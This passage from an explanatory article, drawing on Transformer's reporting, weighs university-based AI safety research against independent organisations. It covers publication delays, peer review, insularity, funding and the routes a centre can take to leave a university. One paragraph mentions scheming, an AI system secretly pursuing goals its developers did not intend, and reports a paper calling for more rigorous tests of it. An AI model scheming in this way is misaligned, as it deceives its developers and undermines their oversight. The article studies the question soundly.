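Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in leading AI research is "like three years in the rest of the world". The delay is a good reason to release results before peer review, but not to leave a university, since academics can post a preprint the day they finish a paper, and most AI researchers do.

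Other people object to writing papers at all. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AI to match human abilities within two years might feel there is no time to write them. A director with that view could still keep a centre inside a university and publish short technical notes, although this would hurt junior staff who want academic jobs.

David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked AI safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in traditional venues. According to Transformer, they told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy and didn't want to. The first reason is what critics mean when they call the field insular.

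### What researchers lose by leaving

A university supplies doctoral students, who do much of the research in computer science for relatively little money. Transformer puts the average computer science stipend at about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. An independent organisation has to recruit and train junior researchers itself. Demand for GovAI's three-month fellowships suggests that it does this well. In 2025, 18,000 people applied and it accepted fewer than one in 200. But the fellowships are too short to replace several years of supervised research.

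Tenure is harder to replace. A tenured professor can criticise a donor or an AI company without much risk to their salary, while the staff of a small nonprofit may depend on one foundation for theirs. They also lose access to university libraries, though this matters less in AI than in most fields because so many papers are free online.

Transformer argues that insularity causes a more serious problem. Many AI safety organisations have the same donors, hire from one another and work in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Researchers who live and socialise together can mistake agreement for evidence. Transformer gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, which also funds many of the groups the article describes.

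One of its examples concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The Oxford neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield led a paper comparing research on scheming with the work of researchers in the 1970s who claimed that apes had learned language. Those researchers had read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Summerfield and his colleagues warned that a close-knit group already worried about dangerous AI could make the same mistake. They took the risk of scheming seriously and called for more rigorous tests.

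Some language researchers in universities also complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, reinvent existing methods because they don't follow the academic literature. A team that spends four months rediscovering a known technique loses more time than a conference review would have taken.

Transformer also links the procedures that slow academic science to public trust. It cites a Pew survey in which a large majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. The survey doesn't show that peer review is the reason for this trust, since most people know little about how journals work. But a minister deciding whether to act on a warning about AI will probably want to know whether anyone outside the field has checked it.

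### Does speed matter more?

Supporters of independent research reply that careful review is little use if it comes too late. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called academia the world's way of telling "knowledge from quackery" and urged AI safety researchers to publish more peer-reviewed papers. One reader answered that academia might solve the problem of aligning AI with human goals in 100 years, but the solution was needed in ten.

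Both numbers were guesses. Much of the disagreement was about incentives. The same critic thought that academics choose small problems they can publish quickly, while hard ones get little attention. The essay favoured measurable progress on small problems over vague ideas about large ones. Each side could point to successes. Much of the best-known research on how AI models work internally came from companies, but university researchers developed LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions.

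Another reader, Steven, suggested deciding by project and person, and the author agreed. This is sensible, since some research goes out of date much faster than the rest.

Academic peer review is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. Reviewers are unpaid, and some overworked academics now use ChatGPT to write their reviews, a practice that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has condemned. Independent organisations can arrange their own reviews. For example, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed a GovAI report on AI and bioterrorism. Their central estimates were similar to the report's, with high uncertainty. However, an organisation that picks its own reviewers can avoid its harshest critics. It could reduce this problem by inviting at least one known opponent and publishing every review alongside its own replies.

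### Comparing the routes

The table compares the routes open to an existing centre. It leaves out ARIA because a centre would apply to ARIA for money rather than join it. The setup times for fiscal sponsorship and FROs are rough estimates.

| Route | Setup time | Running cost | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting charity | Days per request once accepted; BERI's 2023 application round was open for seven weeks | Free to groups BERI selects | Ethics review, academic appointments, most visa delays |
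| Fiscal sponsor | One to three months | 10–15% of revenue at the sponsors above | Delays at the sponsor itself, or its financial trouble |
| Spin-out | Over three years to full independence for GovAI, which had a host in the meantime | All administration and premises; GovAI spent $11.9m in total in 2025 | Notice periods, dependence on a few donors, loss of outside scrutiny |
| FRO or Tech Lab | A year or more to plan and raise money | Tens of millions of dollars over its life | Questions that change after the plan is fixed |

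A supporting charity is the best first choice for a centre that still gets on with its department, because it is cheap and easy to stop using. The director should tell the department about the charity early, since administrators may reasonably object if they find staff they don't know working in the building.

A spin-out makes more sense when the university won't let a funded centre hire at all. The team can move to a fiscal sponsor first and build its own administration later, as GovAI did. Some researchers could keep part-time university posts to preserve their access to students and seminars, but they would need the university's approval for their outside work.
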